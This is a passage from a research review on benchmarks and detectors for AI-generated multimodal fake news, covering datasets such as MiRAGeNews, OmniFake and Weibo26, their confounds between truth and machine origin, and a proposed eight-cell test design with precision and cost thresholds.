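In *MiRAGeNews*, Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) started from 6,500 photographs and captions in *The New York Times*. For each caption, GPT-4 wrote a fictional one that kept the original names and "could be considered harmful or misleading". The image generator Midjourney 5.2 then made a news photograph from each new caption, in the same proportions as the original photograph. The team chose Midjourney because its pictures looked very realistic and it refused fewer such requests than other generators.

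Each pair has one label, either "both parts real" or "both parts generated". The main test has 250 pairs of each kind. Four more tests of the same size use news from the BBC or CNN and pictures from DALL-E 3 or Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 classified the pairs zero-shot. MiRAGe, the team's own detector, was trained on *New York Times* pairs with Midjourney pictures.

| Test set | GPT-4o: fakes caught | GPT-4o: F1 | Gemini 1.5: fakes caught | Gemini 1.5: F1 | MiRAGe: fakes caught | MiRAGe: F1 |
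|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, Midjourney | 3.6% | 0.07 | 14.0% | 0.24 | 98.4% | 0.98 |
| BBC, DALL-E 3 | 80.2% | 0.89 | 68.0% | 0.76 | 90.0% | 0.86 |
| CNN, DALL-E 3 | 85.5% | 0.92 | 75.8% | 0.80 | 87.2% | 0.81 |
| BBC, SDXL | 25.3% | 0.40 | 38.5% | 0.52 | 91.2% | 0.87 |
| CNN, SDXL | 41.1% | 0.58 | 51.4% | 0.62 | 95.6% | 0.86 |

On the main test, GPT-4o accepted all 250 real pairs and caught 9 of the 250 generated ones. Every flag was correct, so its precision was 1, but its recall was only 0.036. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers:

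F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.036 / (1 + 0.036) = 0.07.

GPT-4o labelled almost every pair real, and its accuracy was 51.8%. Random guessing would have been about as accurate, but would have flagged around 125 pairs of each kind. Gemini 1.5 also labelled most pairs real, correctly flagging 35 generated pairs and wrongly flagging 3 real ones.

GPT-4o did far better on pictures from DALL-E 3. Huang and colleagues speculate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on images from DALL-E, another OpenAI model. But Google's Gemini 1.5 also did much better on these pictures, though its gain was smaller. Part of the reason may therefore be that they looked more artificial.

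The caption also affected the verdicts. When GPT-4o judged only the pictures in the four additional tests, it detected 70.4% of the generated ones on average. With the captions, it detected 58.0%, though its few false alarms disappeared. A caption that fits the picture may have made it more believable. Gemini 1.5, however, detected more with captions (58.4%) than without them (43.7%).

#### How the trained detector works

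MiRAGe has an image part and a text part. The image part combines a classifier for the whole picture with 300 small ones, each trained on crops of one type of object, such as a human head or a plastic bag. Generators often get a single object wrong, and the small classifiers can pick that up. The text part combines a classifier on the caption's embedding with 18 features that a language model extracts, including whether the caption uses sensational language. MiRAGe then averages the two parts' scores, z_image and z_text, and converts the result to a probability:

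P(generated) = σ((z_image + z_text) / 2).

This formula does not compare the picture with the caption. On the main test, the image part alone was 98.0% accurate and the text part alone was 83.2% accurate, so both Midjourney's pictures and GPT-4's captions contained traces that a detector could learn.

On the four additional tests, MiRAGe's average F1 fell to 0.85. It detected 91.0% of the generated pairs but also flagged 23.6% of the real BBC and CNN pairs. At those rates, if 5% of the posts in a feed were fully generated, only about one flag in six would be correct. HAMMER, an earlier detector that the team trained on the same pairs, scored 0.99 on the main test but averaged 0.80 on the other four. GPT-4 wrote all the fictional captions from the same instructions, which made the tests easier than they could have been.

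Later tests on MiRAGeNews don't always keep familiar and new generators separate. Sharma and Patil pooled the collection's 15,000 pairs and split them again, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Images from DALL-E 3 and SDXL could then appear in the training data, so the 91.6% scored by one of their best detectors isn't comparable with MiRAGe's scores on unfamiliar generators.

### How well people recognize generated pairs

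Huang and colleagues also recruited 112 students from a graduate course on language processing. Each student judged 20 image-caption pairs, and each pair was decided by a majority of three students. The paper reports that the students detected 60.3% of the generated images, 53.5% of the generated captions and 45.8% of the generated pairs, and that they accepted 97% of the real pairs.

These figures are inconsistent. A pair counted as generated if a student suspected either part, so the rate for pairs should be at least as high as the rate for images. The 60.3% nearly equals the students' F1 for whole pairs, 0.604, so it may not be a detection rate.

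The paper compares the students' performance to random guessing, but random guessers would have rejected half of the real pairs, and the students rejected 3%. Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to favor one answer. Their measure of ability is

d′ = z(share of fakes caught) − z(share of real items wrongly flagged),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. From the rates for whole pairs, the students' d′ was z(0.458) − z(0.03) = −0.11 + 1.88, or about 1.8. With the same ability and no preference for "real", they would have been right about 81% of the time on both kinds. Their low detection rate therefore came largely from caution.

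*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study that used d′. In it, 785 participants in the United States, India and Singapore judged 8,925 news items, social media posts and phishing messages made by people or by AI. The AI text came from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the AI images came from Stable Diffusion. The average d′ was 1.64. It was 2.83 for social media posts with both text and visuals, equivalent to 92% accuracy for an unbiased judge, and 0.87, or 67%, for social media text alone.

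A second part therefore seems to help people, though the 2.83 also covers posts that combined generated and human content. Participants said they suspected social media posts mainly because the text and visuals did not match. Such mismatches should be rarer when a generator makes the picture from the text, as in MiRAGeNews. Participants suspected news mainly because the story seemed untrue, so they were partly using falsehood as a sign of machine authorship.

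Recognizing a post as AI-made doesn't always stop people from spreading it. Shen and colleagues found that participants were generally less willing to believe or share posts they thought were AI-generated. But for two groups of 50 posts that participants considered equally likely to be AI-generated, willingness to share averaged 0.65 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The posts in the first group had more emotional impact, and their text and visuals fitted together better.

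### Why one label can't answer both questions

In MiRAGeNews, every generated pair is false and every real pair is true. Two properties that always occur together in the data are said to be confounded, because a score can't show which one a detector responded to. Consider one perfect detector of machine generation and one perfect detector of falsehood:

| Post | Detector of machine generation | Detector of falsehood | In MiRAGeNews? |
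|---|---|---|---|
| True, made by people | passes it | passes it | yes |
| False, fully generated | flags it | flags it | yes |
| True, fully generated | flags it | passes it | no |
| False, made by people | passes it | flags it | no |

Both detectors would score 100% on MiRAGeNews, although they would give different results for every post in the last two rows. The Aldermouth post belongs in the second row if the bridge is standing and in the third if it fell, and the first detector would flag it in both cases.

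The confound also makes a low score hard to interpret. GPT-4o may have failed to notice that Midjourney had made the pictures, or it may have had no way of knowing that the events were fictional. The BBC tests with DALL-E 3 and SDXL help to separate these explanations because they used the same captions with different pictures. GPT-4o caught 80.2% of the DALL-E 3 pairs and 25.3% of the SDXL pairs. With the CNN captions, the rates were 85.5% and 41.1%. A model that had judged the claims would have scored about the same with either generator, so GPT-4o's verdicts must have depended heavily on how the pictures looked.

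### Collections that combine several kinds of fake

Other collections put fully generated posts in with different fakes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFakeBench*, assembled 11,000 pairs:

- 3,300 true pairs with real photographs
- 3,300 false texts with pictures that support them
- 1,100 true texts with altered or generated pictures that contradict the facts
- 3,300 pairs whose text and picture don't match

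Only the second group can contain posts whose text and image are both generated. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the group's false texts, while others came from fact-checked stories and from Wikipedia sentences that people had altered. The images were either generated by SDXL, DALL-E 3 or Midjourney 6 or were real news photographs that fitted the story. Fewer than 3,300 posts, less than 30% of the collection, are therefore fully generated.

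A good overall score on MMFakeBench is weak evidence that a detector can handle posts whose text and image are both generated. If there were 1,000 such posts, a detector could miss every one and still catch 87% of the 7,700 fakes. The evidence-based checker in *Fact or Fake?* could have reached its F1 of 0.81 despite such a failure. Generated images also appear only in the fake groups, so a detector could label every post with a generated image as fake and always be right about those posts.

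MFND, a dataset from May 2025 that Ai and colleagues describe, labels the text and the image separately. Its 125,000 samples cover all four combinations of real or fake text with a real or fake image. The labels show which part is fabricated, but "fake" covers both false and machine-made content, and none of the four combinations fits an accurate text that a machine wrote.

#### OmniFake: three answers for two questions

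Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media*, built OmniFake, a collection of 127,283 posts with three labels: 49,034 real Reddit posts, 24,726 misleading ones made by people, and about 53,500 that the team altered with AI. Some altered posts have a swapped face or a replaced object, and others have an entirely new picture that SDXL made from a description of the original. The language model Qwen3 rewrote headlines to make them false. OmniFake has no separate category for posts whose text and image are both generated.

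A detector has to choose between "real", "human-crafted" and "AI-synthesized". The table gives the share of each type that it labeled correctly.

| Detector | Real | Human-crafted | AI-synthesized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 35.5% | 81.5% | 11.0% |
| Seed-1.5-VL, zero-shot | 70.4% | 60.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, zero-shot | 42.5% | 8.7% | 53.9% |
| UMFDet, trained on OmniFake | 82.4% | 83.5% | 94.1% |

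GPT-4o's 11.0% came from a different kind of error than the failure on Midjourney pictures, although the two results look similar. Only 40.25% of the posts it called human-crafted belonged to that class. The three classes must have been the same size in its test, because its overall accuracy equals the average of its three rates. For every 100 posts of each type, GPT-4o therefore used the human-crafted label about 202 times, and only 81.5 of those were correct. Even if it gave that label to every real post it misclassified, it must also have given it to at least 56 of the 100 AI-synthesized posts.

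GPT-4o thus labeled at least two thirds of the AI-synthesized posts as misinformation, but usually classified them as human-made. It also rejected many real posts, so this doesn't show that it could tell true posts from false ones. On MiRAGeNews it had accepted nearly everything as real, which suggests that the choice of posts and answer options can greatly change a zero-shot model's responses.

UMFDet, Li and colleagues' own detector, is a multimodal model with 0.7 billion parameters. It routes each post to one of three small networks, one for each label, and was trained to write a short explanation with its answer. Its F1 on OmniFake's AI-synthesized posts was 0.95. On news from another collection, DGM4, its accuracy was 53% without further training and 82% after training on DGM4. Its high score on OmniFake therefore depended partly on training on the same tools and sources.

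### Two collections that include true generated posts

A test can show whether a model judges a post's truth or its origin only if it includes machine-made posts that are true. *From Generation to Detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides such posts in MM-Health, a collection of health news with 5,791 articles by people and 28,955 machine-made versions of them, all with pictures. About four fifths of each group is labeled reliable and the rest unreliable.

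GPT-4o summarized each article's topic, and five smaller language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each wrote a new article from the summary. GPT-4o also captioned the pictures. FLUX.1 and four versions of Stable Diffusion then made new pictures from the captions, using the originals as a starting point. Most of the new pictures closely resemble the originals, so they are more like thorough reworkings than pictures made from text alone.

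The models under test had two main tasks. One was to decide whether an article was reliable, and the other was to decide whether people, AI or a mixture of both had made it. The published scores need conversion, because each one covers a group of articles that all have the same correct answer. Suppose a model judges a share r of a reliable group correctly. Its F1 for "reliable" is 2r/(1 + r), and its F1 for "unreliable" is 0, since the group has no unreliable articles to find. The average is

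macro-F1 = r / (1 + r).

A score near 0.5 therefore means that almost every answer was right. If r is exactly 1, the second class drops out of the calculation and the score is 1, which explains why the paper's table contains many values near 0.5 and some of exactly 1. With three possible answers, the highest score below 1 is about 0.33. The percentages below are calculated from GPT-4o's scores on articles with their pictures. The percentages for origin assume that GPT-4o used all three answers at least once in each group.

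| Articles | Reliability: macro-F1 | Reliability: judged correctly | Origin: macro-F1 | Origin: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, by people | 0.499 | over 99% | 0.234 | 54% |
| Unreliable, by people | 0.371 | 59% | 0.263 | 65% |
| Reliable, machine-made | 0.498 | 99% | 0.155 | 30% |
| Unreliable, machine-made | 0.314 | 46% | 0.215 | 48% |

GPT-4o labeled 99% of the reliable machine-made articles as reliable, so unlike Su and colleagues' trained detectors, it did not treat machine authorship as a sign of unreliability. Its weakness was labeling unreliable articles as reliable, especially machine-made ones. It was also poor at recognizing origin. A third task paired the five text generators with the five image generators in all 25 combinations, and F1 scores averaged about 0.2 across the models tested. Text from Gemma 2 was easier to recognize than text from Qwen2.5, but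 no image generator's output was consistently easier to recognize than the others'.

Pictures seemed to help GPT-4o detect unreliable machine-generated articles. It identified about 22% of them from text alone and 46% when it also had the pictures. But the unreliable articles had about eight pictures each and the reliable ones about 1.5, so GPT-4o could have relied on the number of pictures rather than their content.

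The labels are also uncertain. They come from older collections, at least one of which relied on publisher ratings. Each machine-generated version kept the label of its source, but an article rewritten from a short topic summary may have lost the false claim that made the original unreliable. Five reviewers removed low-quality pairs, which is not the same as checking that each falsehood had survived. If many falsehoods disappeared, some of the answers counted as GPT-4o's errors were correct.

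#### True news with a reworked picture

In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues reached a less favorable result with news photographs. Their dataset, DriftBench, has 16,000 items of eight types, based on 2,000 true and 2,000 out-of-context photo-caption pairs from NewsCLIPpings. For one type, GPT-4o paraphrased a true caption and FLUX.1 Redux made a variant of its photograph. For another, GPT-4o invented a false story and FLUX.1 made a picture from it. DriftBench therefore includes true and false posts whose text and image are both machine-generated.

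The next table compares results on the original pairs with results on pairs that have the same captions but reworked pictures. LEMMA, like SNIFFER, is a specialized system that searches for evidence.

| Detector | True pairs accepted: original | True pairs accepted: reworked | False pairs caught: original | False pairs caught: reworked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.6% | 35.7% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
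| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.2% | 53.5% | 87.5% | 91.4% |
| Qwen-VL | 91.1% | 62.7% | 56.3% | 64.7% |
| SNIFFER | 93.2% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 71.1% |
| LEMMA | 92.8% | 83.1% | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The three general models caught slightly more false pairs after the change, but only because they rejected more pairs overall, both true and false. GPT-4o mini accepted three quarters of the true news before the change and just over a third after it. Averaged over both classes and all six detectors in the test, F1 fell by 14.8 points.

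Li and colleagues give two reasons. A small change to a face can lead a model to identify the wrong person, so the caption no longer seems to fit. A new picture also has no earlier copies online, so an image search returns only loosely related pages, or none. Both problems would affect even a true post with a harmless generated illustration.

Whether these rejections were errors depends on what the label "real" means. Three students judged that 98.6% of the reworked true items in a sample had kept their core meaning, and DriftBench therefore labels such items "real". But a reworked photograph of an identifiable person is no longer a photograph of that person, so a model could reasonably reject it as evidence. The score combines whether the report is true with whether the picture is authentic.

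The models probably behaved differently on MM-Health and DriftBench in large part because the material differed. In MM-Health, an article of several hundred words could establish its topic mostly without the pictures. In DriftBench, the captions were short and usually depended on who or what the picture showed. The false items were mismatches between caption and picture, so the task itself directed attention to whether the two agreed.

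### Weibo26 labels both properties

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, built Weibo26 to record truth and machine generation separately. It contains 15,154 Chinese posts from 2024 to 2026, of which 9,473 are true and 5,681 false. Generative models made part of 9,571 of them. The posts belong to six types:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
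| Nothing generated | An original post that reliable sources confirm | An original post that fact-checkers have debunked |
| Generated text, original image | A text based on a real news image that keeps the facts | A text based on a real news image that changes the facts |
| Original text, generated image | An image that fits a true report | An image that fits a false report |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-VL generated the texts, and six image generators, including Flux and SDXL, generated the images. Three reviewers checked every post and kept it only if they all agreed. The collection omits the original of any post that has a generated version, so no detector could compare the two.

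Weibo26's design avoids the confound in MiRAGeNews because true posts can contain generated material and false posts can be entirely human-made. But none of its six types pairs generated text with a generated image.

#### Correcting an overall judgment with local evidence

The team's detector, GAHR (generativity-aware hierarchical reasoning), judges a post as follows:

1. Encoders turn the text and the image into embeddings, both for each as a whole and for its parts.
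2. The text's embedding selects relevant parts of the image, and the image's embedding selects relevant words. A classifier uses the result to produce an overall score, z_G.
3. The model gathers detailed evidence from the text, the image and the match between them, and turns it into a correction, z_L.
4. A small network chooses a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the correction counts.

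The probability that the post is false is then

P(fake) = σ(z_G + γ·z_L).

If z_G is −0.4, the overall judgment puts the chance at 40%. Adding a correction of 1.5, weighted by γ = 0.6, raises the total to 0.5 and the chance to 62%. When labels for machine generation are available, another branch learns to predict whether the text and the image are generated. Training minimizes the loss for truth plus a weighted loss for origin, so what the model learns about origin can also affect its judgment of truth.

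Without the labels for machine generation, GAHR was 91.0% accurate at judging whether posts in Weibo26 were true, with an F1 of 0.905 on false posts. The best of the eight other detectors was 89.5% accurate, with an F1 of 0.847. Adding the labels improved GAHR's accuracy on all six types of post, most clearly on the false ones.

Origin labels may not bring the same improvement on a real platform. The researchers write that the labels supply information "related to sample construction". If false posts are more common in some of the constructed types than in others, the labels help a detector predict whether a post is false. The proportions on Weibo itself could be quite different.

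GAHR judged truth almost entirely from the text. Its accuracy was 88.8% without the image but fell to 64.1% without the text, close to the 62.5% it would get by always answering "true". GAHR doesn't search for outside evidence, so it must rely on patterns in the content of true and false posts. The team kept posts about the same event in the same part of the data so that the model couldn't simply memorize events. Two of its errors still show the limits of relying on such patterns, because they involved stories whose wording doesn't make them obviously true or false. GAHR rejected a true report that thieves in Aichi, Japan, were taking public faucets, perhaps to sell the brass, and accepted a false report that a ceramics museum in Zibo, China, had officially authorized a popular photo spot.

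Separate versions of GAHR detected machine-generated images with 99.4% accuracy and machine-generated text with 82.1% accuracy. The training and test images came from the same six generators, so the image result is much less impressive than it sounds. The text result is lower even under these favorable conditions.

The Weibo26 tests compared GAHR only with detectors trained for the task. They did not include a general multimodal model such as GPT or Gemini, so the results don't show how well a chatbot would judge the posts.

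### No results for the leading models of late 2026

A limited search of papers published since December 2025 found no test of the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families on fully generated posts. For each collection, the table lists the number of such posts and the general models that researchers have tested on it by prompting.

| Collection | Fully generated and true | Fully generated and false | Models tested by prompting |
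|---|---|---|---|
| MiRAGeNews | none | about 7,500 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 |
| MMFakeBench | none | fewer than 3,300 | GPT-4V and 14 others |
| OmniFake | none | some of about 53,500 | GPT-4o, Seed-1.5-VL, Qwen2.5-VL |
| MM-Health | about 23,000 | about 5,600 | GPT-4o and four others |
| DriftBench | about 2,000 | about 2,000 | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen-VL |
| Weibo26 | none | none | none |

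Tests of newer models have covered only parts of the problem, with mixed results. GPT-5.1 was much better than GPT-4o at flagging false machine-written articles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro missed most of the generated documents and screenshots in SYNCRED-BENCH. GPT-4o's F1 of 0.07 is therefore a poor guide to how current models would do on MiRAGeNews, and a higher score there would not show whether they had recognized the false story or the synthetic picture.

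## How to run a test that would answer the question

The question is whether a multimodal model can tell true posts from false ones when generative models made both the text and the image. A test needs true and false posts of that kind, and also posts made by people, because only a comparison with those can show whether the model reacts to the claim or to how the post was made. Crossing the truth of the claim with the source of the text and the source of the image (human or machine for each) gives eight cells. In the examples, the Mill Street bridge has fallen and the town's other bridge, on Quay Road, is still standing.

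| Claim | Text | Image | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Human | Real | A reporter's account of the Mill Street collapse, with a close photograph of the broken span |
| True | Human | Generated | The same account with a generated picture of a broken span |
| True | Machine | Real | A chatbot's version of the account, with the photograph |
| True | Machine | Generated | The chatbot's version with the generated picture |
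| False | Human | Real | A hoaxer's account of a collapse on Quay Road, with the Mill Street photograph |
| False | Human | Generated | The hoaxer's account with the generated picture |
| False | Machine | Real | A chatbot's account of a collapse on Quay Road, with the photograph |
| False | Machine | Generated | That account with the generated picture |

MiRAGeNews fills only the first and last rows, and Weibo26 lacks both rows in which text and image are generated.

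Each comparison changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed:

| What changes | What stays fixed | What a change in the verdicts shows |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, from true to false | Machine text, generated image | Whether the model can judge the truth of a fully generated post |
| The image, from real to generated | Claim and text | How far a synthetic picture shifts the verdict on truth |
| The text, from human to machine | Claim and image | How far machine prose shifts that verdict |

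The first comparison, between true and false posts that are fully generated, answers the main question. If a model labels 90% of both groups false, it has learned nothing about whether the claims are true.

The design can also show whether machine text and a generated image have a combined effect. Let r be the share of true posts that the model calls false. The extra effect of having both is

extra = r(both generated) − r(text only) − r(image only) + r(neither).

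If the rates were, hypothetically, 40%, 10%, 15% and 5%, the extra effect would be 20 percentage points. A test using posts in which only the text or only the image is machine-generated would miss this effect.

Every post needs separate labels for the claim, the text and the image. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the scores it gives claims from fact-checking sites. It scores whether the picture or video is authentic, whether the claim puts it in the right context, whether the claim is true and whether the claim omits something crucial. The overall score is the lowest of the last three, so a synthetic picture does not by itself count against a claim.

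### Choosing events and making the posts

The test should use events that happened after every tested model's training cutoff, because a model may have memorized older claims along with their fact-checks. Rothermel and colleagues found that models performed worse on claims published after their cutoffs. They add new claims every quarter and plan to continue through at least 2028.

Fact-checking sites are a poor source of true claims. Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks that Rothermel and colleagues collected covered a claim that was sound as written, so they had language models write corrected versions of misleading ones. An eight-cell test needs true posts that people wrote, and local news reports and official notices are better sources for those.

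The test should include false posts that change one fact about a real event, such as which bridge fell, and false posts that describe an event that never happened. A search can find the true report behind an altered fact, but it may find nothing about an invented event. Wang and colleagues included both kinds among the generated images in EviLens, the collection they built for *EviScene*.

The team should have several current text generators and image generators each make equal numbers of true and false posts by the same procedure, pairing every text generator with every image generator. It should keep at least one text generator and one image generator out of all training, prompt selection and threshold setting, and report the results for their posts separately. Otherwise, a detector may succeed by recognizing a generator used to develop it.

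The true and false posts should also match in length, topic, publisher and punctuation. In *NepOOC-M*, a Nepali-English collection of out-of-context images, about 98% of the true captions ended with a full stop or the Nepali equivalent, but only 11% of the misleading ones did. A simple classifier using punctuation and similar style features had a macro-F1 of 0.93. When the researcher removed the punctuation and retrained the best multimodal detector, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

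Testing on publishers left out of training did not reveal the problem. The style classifier scored above 0.95 on each of two such publishers, presumably because their captions followed the same pattern. Some pictures in the collection were screenshots of fact-checkers' cards that showed the verdict.

Real and generated images should have the same dimensions and file type, and their metadata shouldn't reveal their origin. The team should then put both kinds through the same resizing, compression and screenshots, and test detectors on the images before and after these changes. If only the generated images looked reposted, a detector could learn to recognize signs of reposting instead of signs of generation. The team should test provenance marks in a separate run, because reading a watermark is a different ability from judging a picture.

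All versions of an event belong in the same data split. This matters even if the model isn't trained on the posts, because the team will use some of them to choose a prompt and a threshold.

The team also has to keep its false posts from circulating. Yang and colleagues plan to publish their code and documentation but share the full set of fake documents only with researchers who agree not to use them deceptively. They will also label each image as synthetic.

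### VERITE and the problem of single-modality shortcuts

A detector may receive both text and image but use only one of them. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in two widely used datasets.

In one Twitter collection, the 1,090 test posts shared only 104 images. A detector scored 83.7% using the image alone and about 80% when the text was added. The best published multimodal detector had reached 83.1%. In one example, the multimodal version of the new detector classified a picture the same way with each of three captions.

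The other collection, COSMOS, had the opposite problem. In many of its false posts, the picture only illustrated a false claim, so the text was enough. A text-only detector scored 72.6%, while two versions that also used the picture scored 66.9% and 61.8%.

VERITE contains 1,000 pairs built to prevent these shortcuts. Papadopoulos and colleagues started with 338 fact-checks of misdescribed pictures and did the following:

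1. They took the picture, the false caption and a true caption from each fact-check.
2. They rewrote both captions in the same form, such as "An image shows...", and removed words such as "allegedly".
3. They searched for a different but related picture to put with the true caption.

Each original picture appears once with its true caption and once with a false one. Nearly every true caption also appears with a wrong picture. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this modality balancing.

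The detector had to classify each pair as true, miscaptioned or out of context, so guessing would score about 33%. The best version scored 52.1% with both inputs, 43.7% with text alone and 34.8% with the image alone. Balancing removed nearly all of the advantage the detector could get from the image alone. Text alone still helped, probably because each false caption appeared in only one class.

The eight-cell design can balance the posts further by pairing each account, true or false, with both the Mill Street photograph and the generated picture. A detector then can't tell from the picture alone whether a post is true, or from the text alone whether the picture is synthetic.

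Balancing doesn't remove every shortcut, particularly when a detector can search. In the follow-up *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on six similarity scores between the text, the picture and the closest search results. It scored 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings, slightly above the much more complex SNIFFER. The true pairs came from large news sites, so a search often returned the original article, and a close match indicated that a pair was likely to be true.

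On VERITE, the same classifier scored 80.5% at separating true pairs from out-of-context ones. It scored 51.2% at separating true pairs from miscaptioned ones, and caught only 12.4% of the miscaptioned pairs. A false caption can differ from the true one only in a name or date.

Control runs can reveal such shortcuts before anyone publishes a score. *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story* (2025) lists five useful runs: the full post, the text with a blank white image, the image without the text, the post with its text swapped for another post's, and the post with its image swapped for another post's. Swapping images is useful alongside blanking them because a blank image is unusual and may itself disturb the model. In *NepOOC-M*, blanking or swapping the pictures changed at most one of the detector's 228 verdicts.

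### Asking the models and the people

The model should judge whether the claim is true and, in a separate session, whether a generative model made the text or the image, so that neither answer influences the other. A further run can include both questions in one session, in random order, to measure that influence.

Accuracy also depends on when the model receives the text. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested models on pictures that conflict with common sense, accompanied by false text. GPT-5.1 was right 7.9% of the time, despite instructions to prioritize the picture. Its accuracy rose to 84.2% when the procedure first obtained a description of the picture without the text, then weighed the two against each other. Researchers who test only one procedure could therefore mistake the effect of a poor procedure for a model's inability to see.

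The test should allow "can't tell" as an answer and also ask the model for a probability. Rothermel and colleagues use a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true) and score the squared error, which penalizes a confident mistake much more than an admission of uncertainty. If a claim is false, the squared error is 0.25 for an answer of −0.5, 1 for an answer of 0 and 4 for an answer of 1.

Each model should judge every post with search off and with search on. For a fair comparison, all models need the same search results, saved at set times such as one hour and one day after the event. The team should block fact-checks and copies of the test posts, and record which pages each model used.

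A model can give different answers to the same question, so the test should run it several times on each post, for example five. Five runs on 500 events still cover only 500 events, so the margin of error should be based on 500, not 2,500.

People should judge the same posts with the same search results and a time limit. Each person should see only one version of an event. In Yang and colleagues' test, individual students wrongly flagged between 12% and 68% of the real images, so a handful of judges would be an unreliable baseline. Professional fact-checkers should form a separate group, because they may use the search results much better than other people.

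### How faults show in the results

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| The model remembers the events | Its score falls on events after its training cutoff |
| A supposedly multimodal detector ignores the picture | Its score survives removing or swapping the image |
| The detector ignores the text | Its score survives removing or swapping the text |
| Length or punctuation gives away the label | A simple classifier that uses only those features beats chance |
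| The image format gives away the label | A classifier that uses only dimensions and file type beats chance |
| The detector has learned particular generators | Its score falls on the generators held back |
| The detector relies on traces that reposting destroys | Its score falls after resizing and compression |
| Versions of one event are in both training and test data | The score falls when the team splits the data by event |
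| The search supplies the answer | The score falls when the team blocks fact-checks and original articles |
| The model treats "generated" as "false" | It rejects true generated posts more often than true human-made ones |
| The wording of the question drives the verdict | Verdicts change when the order or answer options change |

A lower score on the newer set doesn't always prove the fault. Later events may be harder to judge, for example. The older and newer sets should therefore have similar topics and the same mix of true and false claims.

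### What happens when fakes are rare

False posts may be rare on a platform, which lowers a detector's precision. If p is the share of posts that are fake, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

The table applies this to rates that Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.6 (69.5% and 4.0%) and the commercial detector Hive (75.2% and 0.9%). Those rates are for recognizing AI-generated images of documents and screens, so they don't show how well either system would detect false posts.

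| Fakes among 10,000 posts | Rates | Fakes caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 69.5% and 4.0% | about 70 | 396 | 15% |
| 100 (1%) | 75.2% and 0.9% | about 75 | about 89 | 46% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 69.5% and 4.0% | 695 | 360 | 66% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 75.2% and 0.9% | 752 | 81 | 90% |

When 1% of posts are fake, even the better detector flags more real posts than fake ones. When 10% are fake, nine out of ten posts it flags are fake.

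Whether a given precision is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged post. Let c be the harm of acting on a genuine post and b the benefit of acting on a fake one. Acting does more good than harm when

precision > c / (c + b).

The costs are a matter of judgment, but some invented values show how the rule works:

- **Automatic removal.** If removing a genuine post does 20 times as much harm as removing a fake one does good, precision has to exceed 95%. None of the four rows reaches that.
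- **Labeling.** If a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, precision has to exceed 50%. Both detectors pass when 10% of posts are fake, and neither passes at 1%.
- **Human review.** If checking a genuine post costs a tenth of what finding a fake is worth, 9% is enough, and all four rows pass. At 1%, reviewers would read about seven flagged posts per fake with the first detector and about two with the second, compared with 100 if they picked posts at random.

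Yang and colleagues likewise warn against accusing a source of fabrication based only on a detector's result. A label also has to match what the detector measured, so these rates could support one like "possibly AI-generated", but not "false".

False positive rates this low are hard to measure. Hive flagged 4 of 450 real images, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 0.35% to 2.3%. If 1% of images were fake, its precision could be from 69% down to 25%.

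A detector that removes posts automatically would need a much larger test. If 1% of posts are fake and the detector catches 75% of them, it can wrongly flag only about one genuine post in 13,000 to reach 99% precision. If a detector raises no false alarms on n genuine posts, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 3/n. Showing that a detector meets this standard would therefore take about 39,000 genuine posts with no false alarms.

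### What would count as "yes", "no" and "only with search"

The team should fix the pass mark before seeing results. If people will review the flagged posts, a reasonable mark is that the model catches at least 70% of false fully generated posts and flags at most 5% of true ones. If 10% of the posts were false, precision at those limits would be 61%. The model should meet both limits on events after the cutoff, held-back generators and reposted images.

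To pass, a model's measured rates must clear their limits by enough that the whole 95% confidence interval for each rate does too. With 500 events, each with a true and a false version, the full design has 4,000 posts, including 500 true and 500 false posts that are fully generated. If a model caught 375 of those false posts (75%), the interval would start at about 71%. If it also flagged 15 of the true ones (3%), the interval for that rate would end at about 4.9%, and the model would pass. A model fails if the interval for either rate lies entirely on the wrong side of its limit.

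| Without search | With search | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Fails | Passes | Only with search |
| Fails | Fails | No |
| Either result is too close to call | | Undecided, so the test needs more events |

If a model passes only without search, the search results are misleading it, and the team should report that separately.

With search on, a correct verdict should count only if the pages the model cites support it. Otherwise, a lucky guess after an irrelevant search would count as evidence for the answer "only with search".

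None of the systems in Wang and colleagues' main results would meet this standard, although their test used images without captions, some real and some generated. With search, GPT-5.5 rejected 72% of the images that the facts refuted, but also 16% of those that the facts supported. Without search, GLM-4.6V rejected only 4.5% of the supported images, but also only 24% of the refuted ones.

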